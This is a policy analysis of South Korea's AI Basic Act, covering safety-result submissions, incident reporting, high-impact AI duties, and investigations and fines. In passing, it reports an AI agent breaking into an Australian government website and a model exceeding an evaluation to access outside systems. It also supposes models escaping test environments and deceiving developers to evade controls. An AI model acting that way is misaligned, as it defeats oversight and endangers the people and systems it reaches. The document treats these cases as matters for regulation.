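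Article 32 doesn't specify who in the ministry reads the results, or how soon. The experts at the Korean AISI are the obvious people to read them. Lee notes that the Act tasks the minister with establishing, designating or operating such an institute, so the ministry could easily pass the results on. KLRI (2026), a government institute for legal research, translates the title of Article 39 as "Delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks", and that article might provide a formal route. But Article 32 doesn't require the ministry to share anything with the institute, so a generalist might file away a hacking score that a specialist would have raised with the developer.

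Article 32 also has no confidentiality rule of its own. Baker Botts describes a duty to post the main safety measures for high-impact AI on a website, with trade secrets removed, but mentions no duty to publish Article 32 results. South Korea's general law on access to government information lets agencies withhold business secrets and matters of national security, which would probably protect much of a submission from outside requests.

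A developer may still worry about leaks, and not only for commercial reasons, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank could help someone else do it. Companies have a fair case for leaving out the method, such as the exact instructions the testers used, but a much weaker one for leaving out the outcome. The ministry can learn that the model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without learning how to repeat them. A notice could require the developer to report the outcome but let it keep the method on its own premises for officials to inspect.

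### Whether to wait for the working group

MSIT launched the AI Basic Act Improvement Working Group in March 2026, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. The ministry said its earlier consultations had raised points that needed more discussion, or changes to the Act and the decree. BSA, a member of the group, wants MSIT to hold back the notice until the group has finished and the ministry has settled any amendments, and then to consult again on a new draft.

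BSA's best argument is that the notice would decide questions the group is supposed to consider, including whether training compute is still the right criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear it. If the group recommended applying the duty only to models and the Assembly agreed, hundreds of app makers might have prepared submissions for nothing. BSA adds that businesses would have to prepare their paperwork, risk assessments and reporting procedures twice, and that a fourth layer of rules would make an already complicated law harder to follow.

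The cost argument is weaker for the largest developers. Any sensible version of the rules would require most of the work of testing a model for dangerous abilities and recording the results. 김동원 notes that the EU already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks, and that California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. MSIT will also generally put off investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration.

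In its December 2025 comments, written before the working group existed, BSA urged the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which include the duties on transparency, safety and high-impact AI. This suggests that BSA would have found some reason to ask for a delay anyway, though its present argument could still be right.

One reason to issue binding rules now is that the duty has been in force since January. Without the notice, companies must still comply but have no firm date or list of contents, and the least forthcoming developer can decide how little to send. BSA's filing gives no date for the end of the group's work, and any amendment to the Act would then have to pass the Assembly. MSIT can amend a notice without a vote there, so a notice is much easier to correct.

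Guidelines alone have not cleared up confusion about other parts of the Act. 조벼리 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, reported that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about transparency, even though detailed guidelines on that duty already existed. According to 안, the sponsors of the August bill on dangerous models also complain that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI.

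An incident in Australia makes waiting look riskier. 김동원 reports that in September 2026, OpenAI informed the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. The government judged that the company had disclosed too little and now plans to make incident reporting mandatory. A Korean notice on routine submissions wouldn't have prevented the break-in, but the incident counts against letting developers decide what a disclosure contains.

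MSIT could also split the notice, setting the contents and deadlines now for companies that trained their own models and sell them directly, and leaving modified models and app makers until the group reports. BSA mainly wants the group to settle who is covered, which has little effect on what those companies must submit or when.

### A sample submission

The table below shows what the developer in the earlier example might send on 1 June 2027. The company and the model are invented, and the layout is not MSIT's. The previous model used 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, which was below the threshold, so the ministry has no earlier submission to compare this one with.

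| Line | Entry | Would it reveal a jump in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOPs | No. More compute only makes a jump more likely |
| 2. Stage of use | Company engineers since 2 April; public since 10 May | No |
| 3. Risk management | A risk committee meets monthly and follows an international standard | No |
| 4. Risks identified | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of privacy | No |
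| 5. Tests carried out | Staff and outside experts tested hacking ability for three weeks | No |
| 6. **Hacking test result** | **Took over a replica bank network, without help, in 14 of 20 attempts on 20 April** | **Yes, if the reader knows what earlier models could do** |
| 7. **Previous model, same test** | **1 of 20 attempts** | **Yes, together with line 6** |
| 8. **Cyber risk before safeguards** | **High; previous model medium** | **Partly. It shows a rise but not its size or cause** |
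| 9. Safeguards | A filter blocked 99% of requests for help with attacks | No |
| 10. Cyber risk after safeguards | Low; previous model low | No. It makes the two models look alike |
| 11. Incident system | Staff monitor use day and night and can suspend the service | No |

Without lines 6, 7 and 8, the submission would still cover every step in Article 32. It would name the risks, rate the cyberattack risk, describe the safeguards and explain how the company handles incidents. An official would see a low cyber risk and a filter that works well, and might reasonably look no further. A developer whose model had failed all 20 attempts could send almost the same document.

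Line 7 is the easiest to overlook, but without its comparison to the previous model, an official who doesn't follow hacking tests closely can't tell whether 14 successes out of 20 is alarming or ordinary. The comparison works only if the developer gave both models the same test and tools. If a company switched to a harder replica network, it could report 3 successes in 20, and the new model would look barely better than the old one even if the old one could not have broken into the harder network at all. For officials to see the improvement, the notice would have to require the developer to run the previous model on the new test too.

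## Reporting a safety incident in South Korea

Article 8(3) of the Draft Notice would also require the operator of covered AI to report an AI-related safety incident to MSIT in three stages, starting within a day. These deadlines are much shorter than any MSIT has proposed for Article 32 results, but they start to run only after an incident.

### Three reports in sixteen days

Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) malfunctions and deletes part of a hospital's patient records. The agent runs on covered AI. The developer learns of the deletion at 09:00 on 1 June and files its first report the next morning.

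| Report | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The incident has occurred | 24 hours after becoming aware | 09:00 on 2 June |
| Initial response | 7 days after the first report | 9 June |
| Results of handling the incident | 15 days after the first report | 17 June |

The last report must contain:

- the cause of the incident
- the scale of the harm
- the follow-up measures, including how the company removed any remaining risk
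- a plan to prevent a recurrence

BSA gives no such list for the first two reports. The first would probably be short, because a day after the hospital's call, the developer may know little except that the records are gone.

The Korean version of the filing makes clear that both later periods run from the date of the first report. The English text alone could mean that the 15 days start with the second report, which would move the last deadline to 24 June. A company that reports early brings its other deadlines forward. If the developer had told MSIT on the afternoon of 1 June, the other reports would have been due on 8 and 16 June.

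MSIT has cut the first deadline after a serious incident from seven days in the 2025 draft to one. According to Baker Botts, the 2025 package also expected operators to monitor their AI in real time, grade the severity of incidents, roll back faulty releases and notify users. A company would have to do much of this while writing its first report. The deadlines may change again before MSIT adopts the notice.

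The procedure applies only to covered AI. If the same agent ran on a model below the compute threshold, its developer would not have to report the incident to MSIT, even if the hospital lost the same records.

The duty's legal basis is also open to some argument. Article 32 of the Act requires a system for monitoring and responding to incidents and requires operators to submit "results", but it doesn't mention a report on each incident. A company might argue that MSIT has gone beyond what the Act delegated to it, though MSIT could reasonably answer that an incident report is one of the results of running the system. BSA calls the reporting duty "additional" but doesn't argue that it is unlawful.

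### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident depends on the draft's definition of risk, the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. The Korean version adds that the harm may arise at any stage of the AI's life cycle. An AI-related safety incident then needs both an outcome and a cause:

1. A risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises.
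2. The reason is a malfunction of an AI "or a similar cause".

A capability finding such as the bank test meets neither condition, because it shows a higher risk rather than a realised one and the model did not malfunction. A model that took over the replica in 20 of 20 attempts would be no closer to an incident than one that did so once.

The Korean wording can be read slightly more broadly than the English. It covers cases where 위험 actually arises and, separately, cases where serious 위해 to public safety arises. 위해 means harm, but 위험 ordinarily means danger, which can arise without hurting anyone. MSIT could rely on that difference if it wanted reports of close calls. However, the draft defines 위험 as a possibility of harm, and a rule that applied whenever such a possibility arose would cover nearly everything, so the narrower English reading is probably the intended one. Even the wider reading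 wouldn't cover the bank test, because there was no malfunction.

The second condition could also exclude some cases of real harm. If criminals ask the model to lock a hospital out of its patient records and it does, the hospital suffers as much as it would from a faulty agent, but the model has worked as its users wanted. BSA assumes that incidents include "malicious exploitation", and the Korean phrase 장애 등, roughly "faults and the like", may be broad enough to cover misuse. MSIT could also treat the failure of the filter that should have refused the request as the malfunction. But a company's lawyer could argue that misuse is not covered. The ambiguity matters because misuse is probably the main way a model's hacking ability would hurt people. Adding the word "misuse" to the definition would remove it.

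### Escapes, thefts and near misses

Several other events fall between a test result and an obvious accident. The answers below follow the narrower reading, and MSIT has not ruled on any of these cases.

| Event | Has anyone suffered harm? | Is there a malfunction or similar cause? | Incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model leaves its test environment and copies a real bank's customer records | Yes, to privacy | Probably | Probably |
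| A model leaves its test environment and reaches a server with no personal data | No | Probably | Probably not |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Not yet | Not in the AI | Probably not |
| Hospital staff stop a faulty agent before it deletes anything | No | Yes | Probably not |

The Draft Notice has no separate category for models that escape a test, though the South Korean government knows that this can happen. According to a post on the developers' forum PyTorchKR, *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a footnote to the government's non-binding AI ethics principles of August 2026 mentions a developer's disclosure that its model had gone beyond the intended scope of an evaluation and accessed outside systems.

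Whether the developer must report an escape therefore depends on what the model happens to find outside. Copying customers' records would probably count as an incident, because privacy is a fundamental right under the South Korean constitution. If the same model escaped the same way but reached an empty server, there would probably be no incident, though officials could learn just as much from the escape about the model's abilities and the weakness of the developer's controls.

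A developer might also claim that the Act doesn't apply to a model it has not yet offered to anyone. 김동원 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a similar concern from 강지원, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee. A lender that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an AI business operator. 강지원 did not endorse that reading and wants the law to rule it out. If the reading is correct, the reporting procedure might not cover a model that escapes from its developer's own laboratory, even if it harms somebody.

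Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters. When the theft happens, though, nobody outside the company has been harmed yet, and the failure is in the company's security rather than its AI. The duty to report might therefore begin only when the thief uses the copy to hurt someone, and by then the developer may have no way of knowing which model was responsible.

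MSIT might still learn of the theft through South Korea's Network Act, a general law on online services that requires providers to report hacking of their systems within 24 hours. But that report would concern the break-in and might include nothing about what the stolen model can do.

When hospital staff stop a faulty agent in time, the developer learns nearly as much from the near miss as it would from an accident, with far less harm. The developer would presumably update its risk assessment, and MSIT might see the change in a later submission under Article 32. Under the wider Korean reading, the developer would instead have to report within a day, since a patient whose records are about to disappear is in real danger. This is the only case in the table where the choice between the two readings clearly matters, and MSIT ought to say which it means.

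### The objections to the draft

BSA accepts that companies should report serious incidents, but objects to how the draft defines them and to the deadlines. Some of its objections are much better than others.

**Vague harms.** The draft does not state whether an infringement of a person's "body" requires physical injury, or how bad the injury must be. Fundamental rights are broader still, and BSA points out that they include equality, freedom of occupation, and the protection of honour and property. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone has arguably infringed that person's honour, and the infringement need not be serious, because the definition applies the word "serious" only to harm to public safety.

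This could produce a very large number of reports. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in a million defames somebody, that makes 100 possible incidents and, at three reports each, 300 reports a day to MSIT from one company, assuming the company learned of every incident. BSA warns that officials would have to search through such reports for the few that matter. But its filing is inconsistent about whether the draft requires them. BSA first calls it "clear" that incidents must meet a high threshold of severity, then complains that companies would have to report inaccurate answers.

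The second reading is closer to the text, so the problem is real. But BSA's proposed list of specified harms, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage, is too narrow. The EU's definition, which the filing cites as a good example, also includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. MSIT could exclude most trivial cases by requiring serious harm in both halves of its definition, and could let a company report repeated instances of one fault together.

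The 24 hours run from when the company becomes aware of an incident, which could mean when it first suspects one, has good reason to believe one occurred, or confirms one. Suppose the hospital knew only that some records were missing when it called the developer on the morning of 1 June. On the morning of 3 June, the developer finds logs that implicate its agent, and on the morning of 10 June, its engineers reproduce the fault. The first report would be due on 2 June if suspicion counts as awareness, 4 June if awareness requires good reason to believe, or 11 June if it requires confirmation.

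BSA wants the reporting period to start when the company confirms an incident. MSIT would probably receive fewer false alarms, but the company could influence its own deadline by taking longer to investigate. BSA also asks for more time to submit the first report. If MSIT allowed 15 days from confirmation, the report would be due on 25 June, more than three weeks after the hospital called. Reasonable belief seems a better starting point, provided that a company can correct or withdraw its first report without penalty.

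A developer may not know that its model has caused harm unless the business using the model tells it. BSA argues that nobody should be responsible for failing to report what they could not reasonably have known. The draft already addresses much of this objection, because a company is not late in reporting an incident it does not yet know about.

The more serious danger is that nobody reports at all. The company that sells the agent to the hospital may know about the deleted records but have no duty to report under Article 32, while the developer, which has that duty, may not know about them. 김동원 reports that 정준화, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, considers the Act inadequate on how developers and operators share responsibility. 정준화 wants companies to keep records from which investigators can reconstruct an accident, and notes that a model may work properly when supplied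 but become faulty after further training or an update. 정준화 also wants the social and economic effects assessed before the Assembly adds new rules. Records would help investigators find the cause afterwards, but MSIT would also need businesses that use covered AI to tell its developer promptly when something goes wrong, so that the 24-hour period starts.

A company must explain in its final report what caused an incident and how it will prevent a recurrence. If it had assessed fewer risks, as BSA fears companies will, an obvious omission would be awkward to explain.

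A better version of this objection, which the filing doesn't make, is that the deadline depends on awareness, so a company has some reason to avoid looking closely at how customers use its AI. Article 32 requires operators to monitor for incidents, but they still have this incentive if MSIT never checks how well they monitor.

BSA has a stronger case that 15 days is too little time for the final report. That may be enough to restore a hospital's records, but finding out why a large model behaved as it did could take months, and a company under pressure might name the first plausible cause. But the filing's alternative, a report "as soon as practicable" with no fixed limit, would give MSIT no date on which to start asking questions. A provisional report after 15 days, with updates until the company has found the cause, would avoid both problems.

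BSA also wants companies to be allowed to use their existing cybersecurity incident procedures, such as those based on ISO/IEC 27035, to deal with remaining risk and prevent recurrence. This seems sensible for a hacked server, but such procedures may not be enough when an AI agent deletes records with no attacker involved.

### Deadlines in the EU and California

BSA argues that the 24-hour deadline is out of step with the EU and California. For the EU, it cites Article 73 of the AI Act, which concerns AI systems classed as high-risk because of particular sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. But the models that Article 32 of the Korean Act is meant to cover are closer to what the EU calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. 김동원 notes that developers of such models have a separate duty under the EU Act to report serious incidents.

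That duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Draft Notice | Covered AI | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a possible death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
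| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Korea's 24-hour deadline is the shortest for an ordinary incident. For the most urgent incidents the difference is smaller, and California's deadline is the same. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, will allow 72 hours for a serious safety incident, according to 김동원. MSIT could reasonably keep the 24-hour deadline for incidents where people are still in danger and allow several days for the rest. The European Code of Practice offers a detailed model, which 최민석 and colleagues translated and explained for Korean readers in *범용인공지능모델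 실천강령 안내서*, a guide from the Korean AISI.

The foreign rules also differ in what they treat as an incident. The EU's Code counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory would have to report within five days. In California, according to BSA, a theft counts only if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is harmed. The rule excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, and it wouldn't cover the bank test in any case, because the model deceived nobody.

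## What the rules on high-impact AI tell the government

Articles 33 to 35 of the Korean Act cover high-impact AI, a category that depends on what people use the AI for, so they can apply to AI that is far too small for Article 32. A company that offers high-impact AI has to document a lot, but it doesn't have to send any of it to MSIT unless the ministry asks.

### How AI becomes high-impact

An AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and its use falls in a listed field. In CSET's translation, Article 2 names ten fields:

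- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
- the main operations of vehicles and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
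- student assessment, up to the end of secondary school

The government can add fields by presidential decree, but it doesn't seem to have done so. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a lawyer's checklist from August 2026, still lists ten fields.

Before offering an AI product, the operator must review for itself whether the AI is high-impact. MSIT released a guideline on how to judge this on the day the Act took effect and a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026). Eichen, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, describes the review as a two-step test in which the operator checks whether the use is in a listed field, then judges how serious the effects could be.

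Whether a system's effects make it high-impact often depends on human review. If a person with real authority examines the AI's output and makes the final decision, the system generally isn't high-impact. It is more likely to be high-impact if that person approves whatever the AI recommends. For decisions about individuals, the operator also considers whether life or safety is at stake, how much the decision changes the individual's rights, and whether they could recover from the harm. Medical devices follow the classes in a separate law on digital medical products.

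### Asking the ministry for confirmation

An operator that can't decide whether its AI is high-impact may ask MSIT under Article 33. The ministry's impact assessment guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), quotes the procedure from the draft Enforcement Decree, so the details are worth checking against the final text.

1. The operator sends a form with an outline of the product, an overview of the training data, material showing how the system works in use and what it produces, and anything else that might help.
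2. The minister considers the field of use, the severity and frequency of the risks, the operator's own review and any advice from an expert committee.
3. The minister replies within 30 days. For a complex or important product, the minister can take up to 30 more but must explain the delay in writing.
4. An operator that disagrees has 10 days to ask the minister to reconsider.
5. The minister must then consult the expert committee and reply within another 30 days.

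If an operator applied on 1 March 2027 and every step took as long as possible, it would get its final answer 100 days later, on 9 June. The quoted procedure doesn't stop the operator from selling the product in the meantime. Eichen describes the answer as administrative guidance that doesn't bind a court, so the operator can't be certain that a court would agree with it.

MSIT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, says that companies may choose whether to ask the ministry to confirm if their AI is high-impact, and that a company which considers its AI high-impact can simply carry out the duties. A company that decides its AI isn't high-impact doesn't have to tell the ministry either. MSIT will therefore hear mainly from companies that are unsure, and it can't use their requests to build a full list of the high-impact AI in South Korea.

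The ministry could learn something about a model's abilities from the request, but only by chance, because the form covers what the product does in its intended use. A developer that had also seen the model break into a replica of a bank's network could leave that out, unless hacking was part of the product.

### What each duty produces

Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to do five things, and under Article 35 they should try to do a sixth. The table shows where the resulting information goes.

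| Duty | What the company produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A policy and a team for finding, assessing and reducing risks | The public gets the main points; the rest stays on file |
| Explanation | A plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data | The public gets the main points; users can ask for explanations |
| User protection | Measures on privacy, testing, monitoring and complaints | The public, except for trade secrets |
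| Human oversight | People who can intervene, and rules on when they should | The public gets the supervisor's name and contact details; the rest stays on file |
| Documentation | A record of all these measures, with evidence | The company keeps it for five years; MSIT can ask for it |
| Impact assessment | An assessment of effects on basic rights | The company's files, unless it chooses to publish |

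None of these duties requires companies to file anything with the government. Article 34 lets the Presidential Council add measures, which might provide a way to require a filing. MSIT can also spell out the existing duties in a notice, but under the Act it can only recommend that companies follow it.

Companies can post the public material on a website or display it at their offices. In its guideline, MSIT tells companies worried about trade secrets that they can focus on their management systems and user-protection procedures rather than technical specifications. An official who read all these pages would learn who handles complaints at each company but very little about what its AI can do.

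The file is much more informative, because it should include the risks the company identified and what it did about them. MSIT can ask to see it and can open an investigation under Article 40, but an official needs some reason to pick that company. According to Eichen, MSIT's guidance sets a one-month deadline for newly discovered risks for developers under Article 32, but Article 34 has no similar deadline. If a company discovered a serious new risk in its hospital software, it would have to manage the risk and update its file, but would not have to alert the ministry.

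ITIF argues that the high-impact label gives companies more paperwork without making them much more accountable. This seems fair for files that no official has to read. A company may still take more care if it knows MSIT might ask for its file. ITIF's complaint is also a reason for the ministry to read a sample of the files every year.

Companies pass much of the information to each other rather than to the government. A business that builds a product on someone else's AI can ask the developer for the material it needs, though the decree only requires the developer to try to cooperate. If the developer has already dealt with risk management, explanation or user protection, and the business hasn't significantly changed the AI's function, the business can rely on that work. Eichen notes that the business must still handle human oversight and documentation itself.

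People affected by a decision may receive less information than the user does. In MSIT's example of software that assesses students, the school and its teachers are the users, while the students are "affected persons". The explanation plan is for users, so a student with a surprisingly low grade might have to depend on the school for an explanation. South Korea's privacy law partly fills this gap by letting people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them.

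### The effort to assess effects on rights

Article 35 requires operators to "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI will affect basic rights before they offer it. An operator can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The assessment covers who might be affected, which of their rights are at stake, how harm could occur, and how to prevent or repair it.

MSIT gives the example of a hospital system that decides which patients need treatment first. The model has learned from biased records and uses homelessness to judge how urgent a case is. It steers a homeless patient towards an alcohol programme, and the patient waits too long for treatment. The company would record the threat to the patient's life and the effects on the patient's family, other vulnerable patients and doctors who rely on the recommendation. MSIT encourages companies to include unlikely scenarios at first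 and narrow the list later.

This is a good way to find dangers in a particular product. However, in the student assessment example, MSIT assigns the work to the company that sells the assessment software, not to the developer of the underlying model. The seller knows how schools will use the software but may know nothing about what the model can do elsewhere.

The government may see some of these assessments when it buys AI products. Article 35 requires public bodies to give priority to high-impact products whose makers have carried out an assessment, so a company bidding for a public contract has a reason to show that it did one. A company that sells only to private hospitals doesn't have that incentive.

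### A simple hiring tool and a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a small company sells a tool that scores job applications on keywords and years of experience. Training the tool took 10^18 FLOPs, a hundred-millionth of the threshold in Article 32. An employer receives 1,000 applications, and the tool selects 100 for a recruiter to read.

Hiring is a listed field, so the company has to consider how serious the effects could be. The system is probably high-impact, because the tool rejects 900 applicants by itself and the recruiter decides only on the other 100. If the recruiter read all 1,000 applications and used the scores only as notes, the same tool probably wouldn't be high-impact. The seller might not know which way its customers use it.

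If the tool is high-impact, the seller has to publish the main points of its risk policy, name a supervisor and keep records for five years. MSIT would receive information only if it asked for it.

A hypothetical model searches computer programs for security flaws. In tests, it finds 40 unknown flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, and it writes working attacks for 25 of them. The developer sells it to software companies for checking their own products. Security testing isn't a listed field, so the developer's review can end there. The developer has no duties under Article 34 and doesn't have to tell MSIT about the 40 flaws. Yet a criminal with the same model could shut down a hospital, which is far worse than anything the hiring tool could do.

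The result might change if another company built the model into a system that runs a power grid. Energy supply is a listed field, and MSIT treats a business that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer too. That business would have to consider misuse and malfunctions in the grid, and it might ask the original developer for test results to put in its file. But MSIT would still see the file only if it asked for it, and all other copies of the model would still not count as high-impact.

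Article 32 could cover the flaw-finding model separately if it met the three conditions for covered AI. Lee notes that one system can fall under both Article 32 and the high-impact rules. A small specialised model could easily fall outside both.

### Rules based on use and rules based on ability

MSIT sensibly focuses on use, because officials can't always identify a system's main danger from its capabilities alone. In its impact assessment guideline, MSIT compares two systems that both recognise patterns and make predictions. One monitors patients in intensive care, where the main danger is a missed diagnosis. The other is a chatbot that answers patients' questions, where the main danger is a leak of private information.

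This works well when people are hurt using a product for its intended purpose. It works badly for hacking or weapons design, because the developer never offers the harmful use. Adding cybersecurity to the list by decree would probably cover the flaw-finding model, but not a general assistant with the same skill whose developer advertises it for writing emails. To cover that assistant, the law would have to classify models by what they can do.

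MSIT's guideline on operators' duties uses rules of this other kind as an example of risk planning: the responsible scaling policies promoted by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance the level of capability at which a model's current safeguards would no longer be enough, and stops deploying or extending the model at that level until the safeguards improve. But this is only an example in a non-binding guideline for companies that already have high-impact AI, so the developer of the flaw-finding model would have no duty to consult it.

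### Confusion over scope in the first year

조벼리 reported help desk queries for the period up to September 2026. At most 249 of them, and probably fewer, were mainly about high-impact AI, because the rest concerned transparency.

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, which 김동원 reported, the lawyer 강지원 described several cases that companies find hard to classify. The Act names loan screening, but it isn't clear whether insurance pricing or automated investing also counts. It names hiring, but companies don't know how to treat AI used in other personnel decisions, such as promotions. When an employee consults an AI's score before deciding, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result.

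강지원 added that if a lender with its own screening AI could argue that it isn't an AI business operator, it might not have to tell applicants that it uses AI, and applicants who don't know can hardly object. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could hurt consumers but may fall outside the legal category.

AI agents make human review harder to judge. 정준화, the National Assembly researcher, pointed out at the same seminar that checking an agent's work afterwards may come too late, while approving every step removes much of the benefit of using one. An operator that relies on human review to stay outside the high-impact category would therefore have to show that the reviewer could step in before the agent acted.

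Critics disagree about what is wrong with the category. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the September 2025 draft decree minimised the Act's reach and made its regulatory functions "largely symbolic". In the insurance example, Article 34 might not protect a customer whose premium doubles after an AI's mistake, which supports the complaint that the category is too narrow.

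Industry groups complain more about vagueness. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, industry representatives raised concerns about high-impact AI and wanted the decree to define clearly whom the rules would cover, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft decree's process for deciding which systems are high-impact. It also wanted separate duties for developers and for businesses that deploy AI, and a definition of "user" limited to the final recipient of a product.

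The category can be both too vague and too narrow. MSIT could make it less vague with fairly little effort by publishing its answers to confirmation requests with the companies' names removed. An insurer could then see how the ministry had treated a similar pricing tool, and consumer groups would know which products to ask the government to add to the category.

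## How South Korea can investigate, fine and reach foreign developers

Article 40 of the Korean Act is MSIT's strongest tool for obtaining files that companies keep private. It lets the Minister of Science and ICT open a fact-finding investigation, but only into a breach or suspected breach of the Act. A model's ability to hack into banks is not in itself a breach, so it isn't enough to open an investigation.

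### What opens an investigation

In its December 2025 comments on the draft Enforcement Decree, BSA lists the duties that the minister can investigate:

- labelling AI-generated output, under Article 31(2) and (3)
- the safety duty and the submission of results, under Article 32(1) and (2)
- the measures for high-impact AI, under Article 34(1)

An outside report or complaint can also start an investigation, but Shin & Kim describe these as complaints about the same violations. The list of violations doesn't name the 24-hour deadline for incident reports, so MSIT would have to treat a late report as a breach of Article 32 itself.

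Once an investigation is open, the minister can demand documents and send officials to the company's offices. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says the officials can examine business records, operational documents and other important material. The analysis doesn't mention running the model, so an official could ask for the records of the bank test but may have no right to repeat it.

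Article 31 of the draft decree would let the minister skip an investigation if the ministry already has enough evidence or if the complaint has an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing officials' work. BSA objects that the draft has no test for an improper purpose. Yoo (2025) reported that month in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that MSIT had nonetheless decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted.

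Complaints may be the most promising way for a capability finding to come out. An engineer who saw the bank test and thinks the company left cyberattacks out of its Article 32 results could tell MSIT, which would then have grounds to ask for the test records. If the engineer were also suing the company over a dismissal, the company could argue that the complaint served a private interest. The draft allows the minister to reject such a complaint but does not require it, so an official who found the evidence convincing could still proceed.

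Companies disliked this power from the start. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* called it one of the law's most controversial provisions and reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a startup. The government already planned to soften it through the decree. According to the newspaper, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the ministry was also considering a grace period for investigations.

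BSA wants the minister to investigate only with reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, and to get a court's approval before sending officials into a company's office. The first request is fair, and a complaint with supporting documents would usually meet that standard. The second is harder to judge because court approval would protect trade secrets from speculative searches, but a judge would want evidence of a breach, and in a case like the bank test most of that evidence is inside the office.

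### A dangerous ability with no suspected breach

Suppose a security researcher abroad publishes evidence that a new model can take over a bank's network, and an official at MSIT reads it. Whether the minister can investigate depends on the model and on what its developer has already filed:

- If the model is covered AI and the developer has missed its deadline for submitting results, the minister can suspect a breach of Article 32.
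- If the developer submitted results but left cyberattacks off its list of risks, the minister can suspect that it failed to identify a risk.
- If the developer listed cyberattacks, rated the risk honestly and described its safeguards, there is probably no breach to suspect.
- If the model is below the compute threshold, Article 32 doesn't apply and gives the minister no grounds at all.

A developer that did its paperwork properly is harder to question than one that did not. The ministry could still ask in writing for the test results, but the developer could decline.

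Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so the official may not know whether the model is covered. The researcher's evidence would help to show that the risk is broad and serious, but not how much compute the training used. MSIT could argue that a very capable model with no submission on file is reason enough to suspect a breach. That reading of the law seems sensible, and it may be the ministry's best way to reach a dangerous model whose developer has reported nothing. But a developer that could show a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOPs would end the Article 32 investigation, even if the model was very good at hacking.

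### Which failures lead to a fine

Article 43 sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about US$21,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives three grounds for imposing it: failing to tell users in advance about the AI, failing to appoint a domestic agent, and failing to comply with a corrective order. For any other breach, MSIT must issue a corrective order before it can impose a fine.

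| Failure | First consequence | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine | At once |
| Not appointing a domestic agent | Fine | At once |
| Not labelling AI-generated output | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| Not taking the measures for high-impact AI | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
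| Not submitting Article 32 results | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| Submitting Article 32 results that omit a test result | Perhaps none, unless the final notice requires test results | If MSIT orders the company to add it and the company refuses |

A developer that submits nothing therefore breaches the Act but does not yet owe a fine. MSIT would first have to establish the breach and order the developer to submit its results, and the developer could avoid the fine by obeying. A chatbot company that does not tell its users they are dealing with AI can be fined without first receiving such an order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) also describes an order before any fine for high-impact AI.

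The law firm Cooley lists refusing a government inspection among the failures that lead to a fine. Chambers, Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum don't, and Chambers cites the paragraph of Article 43 that contains the three grounds for a fine, so Cooley's version is probably wrong. If so, the Act has a serious weakness, because a company could refuse an inspection without being fined. Without the company's records, MSIT might never establish the breach it needs to issue an order.

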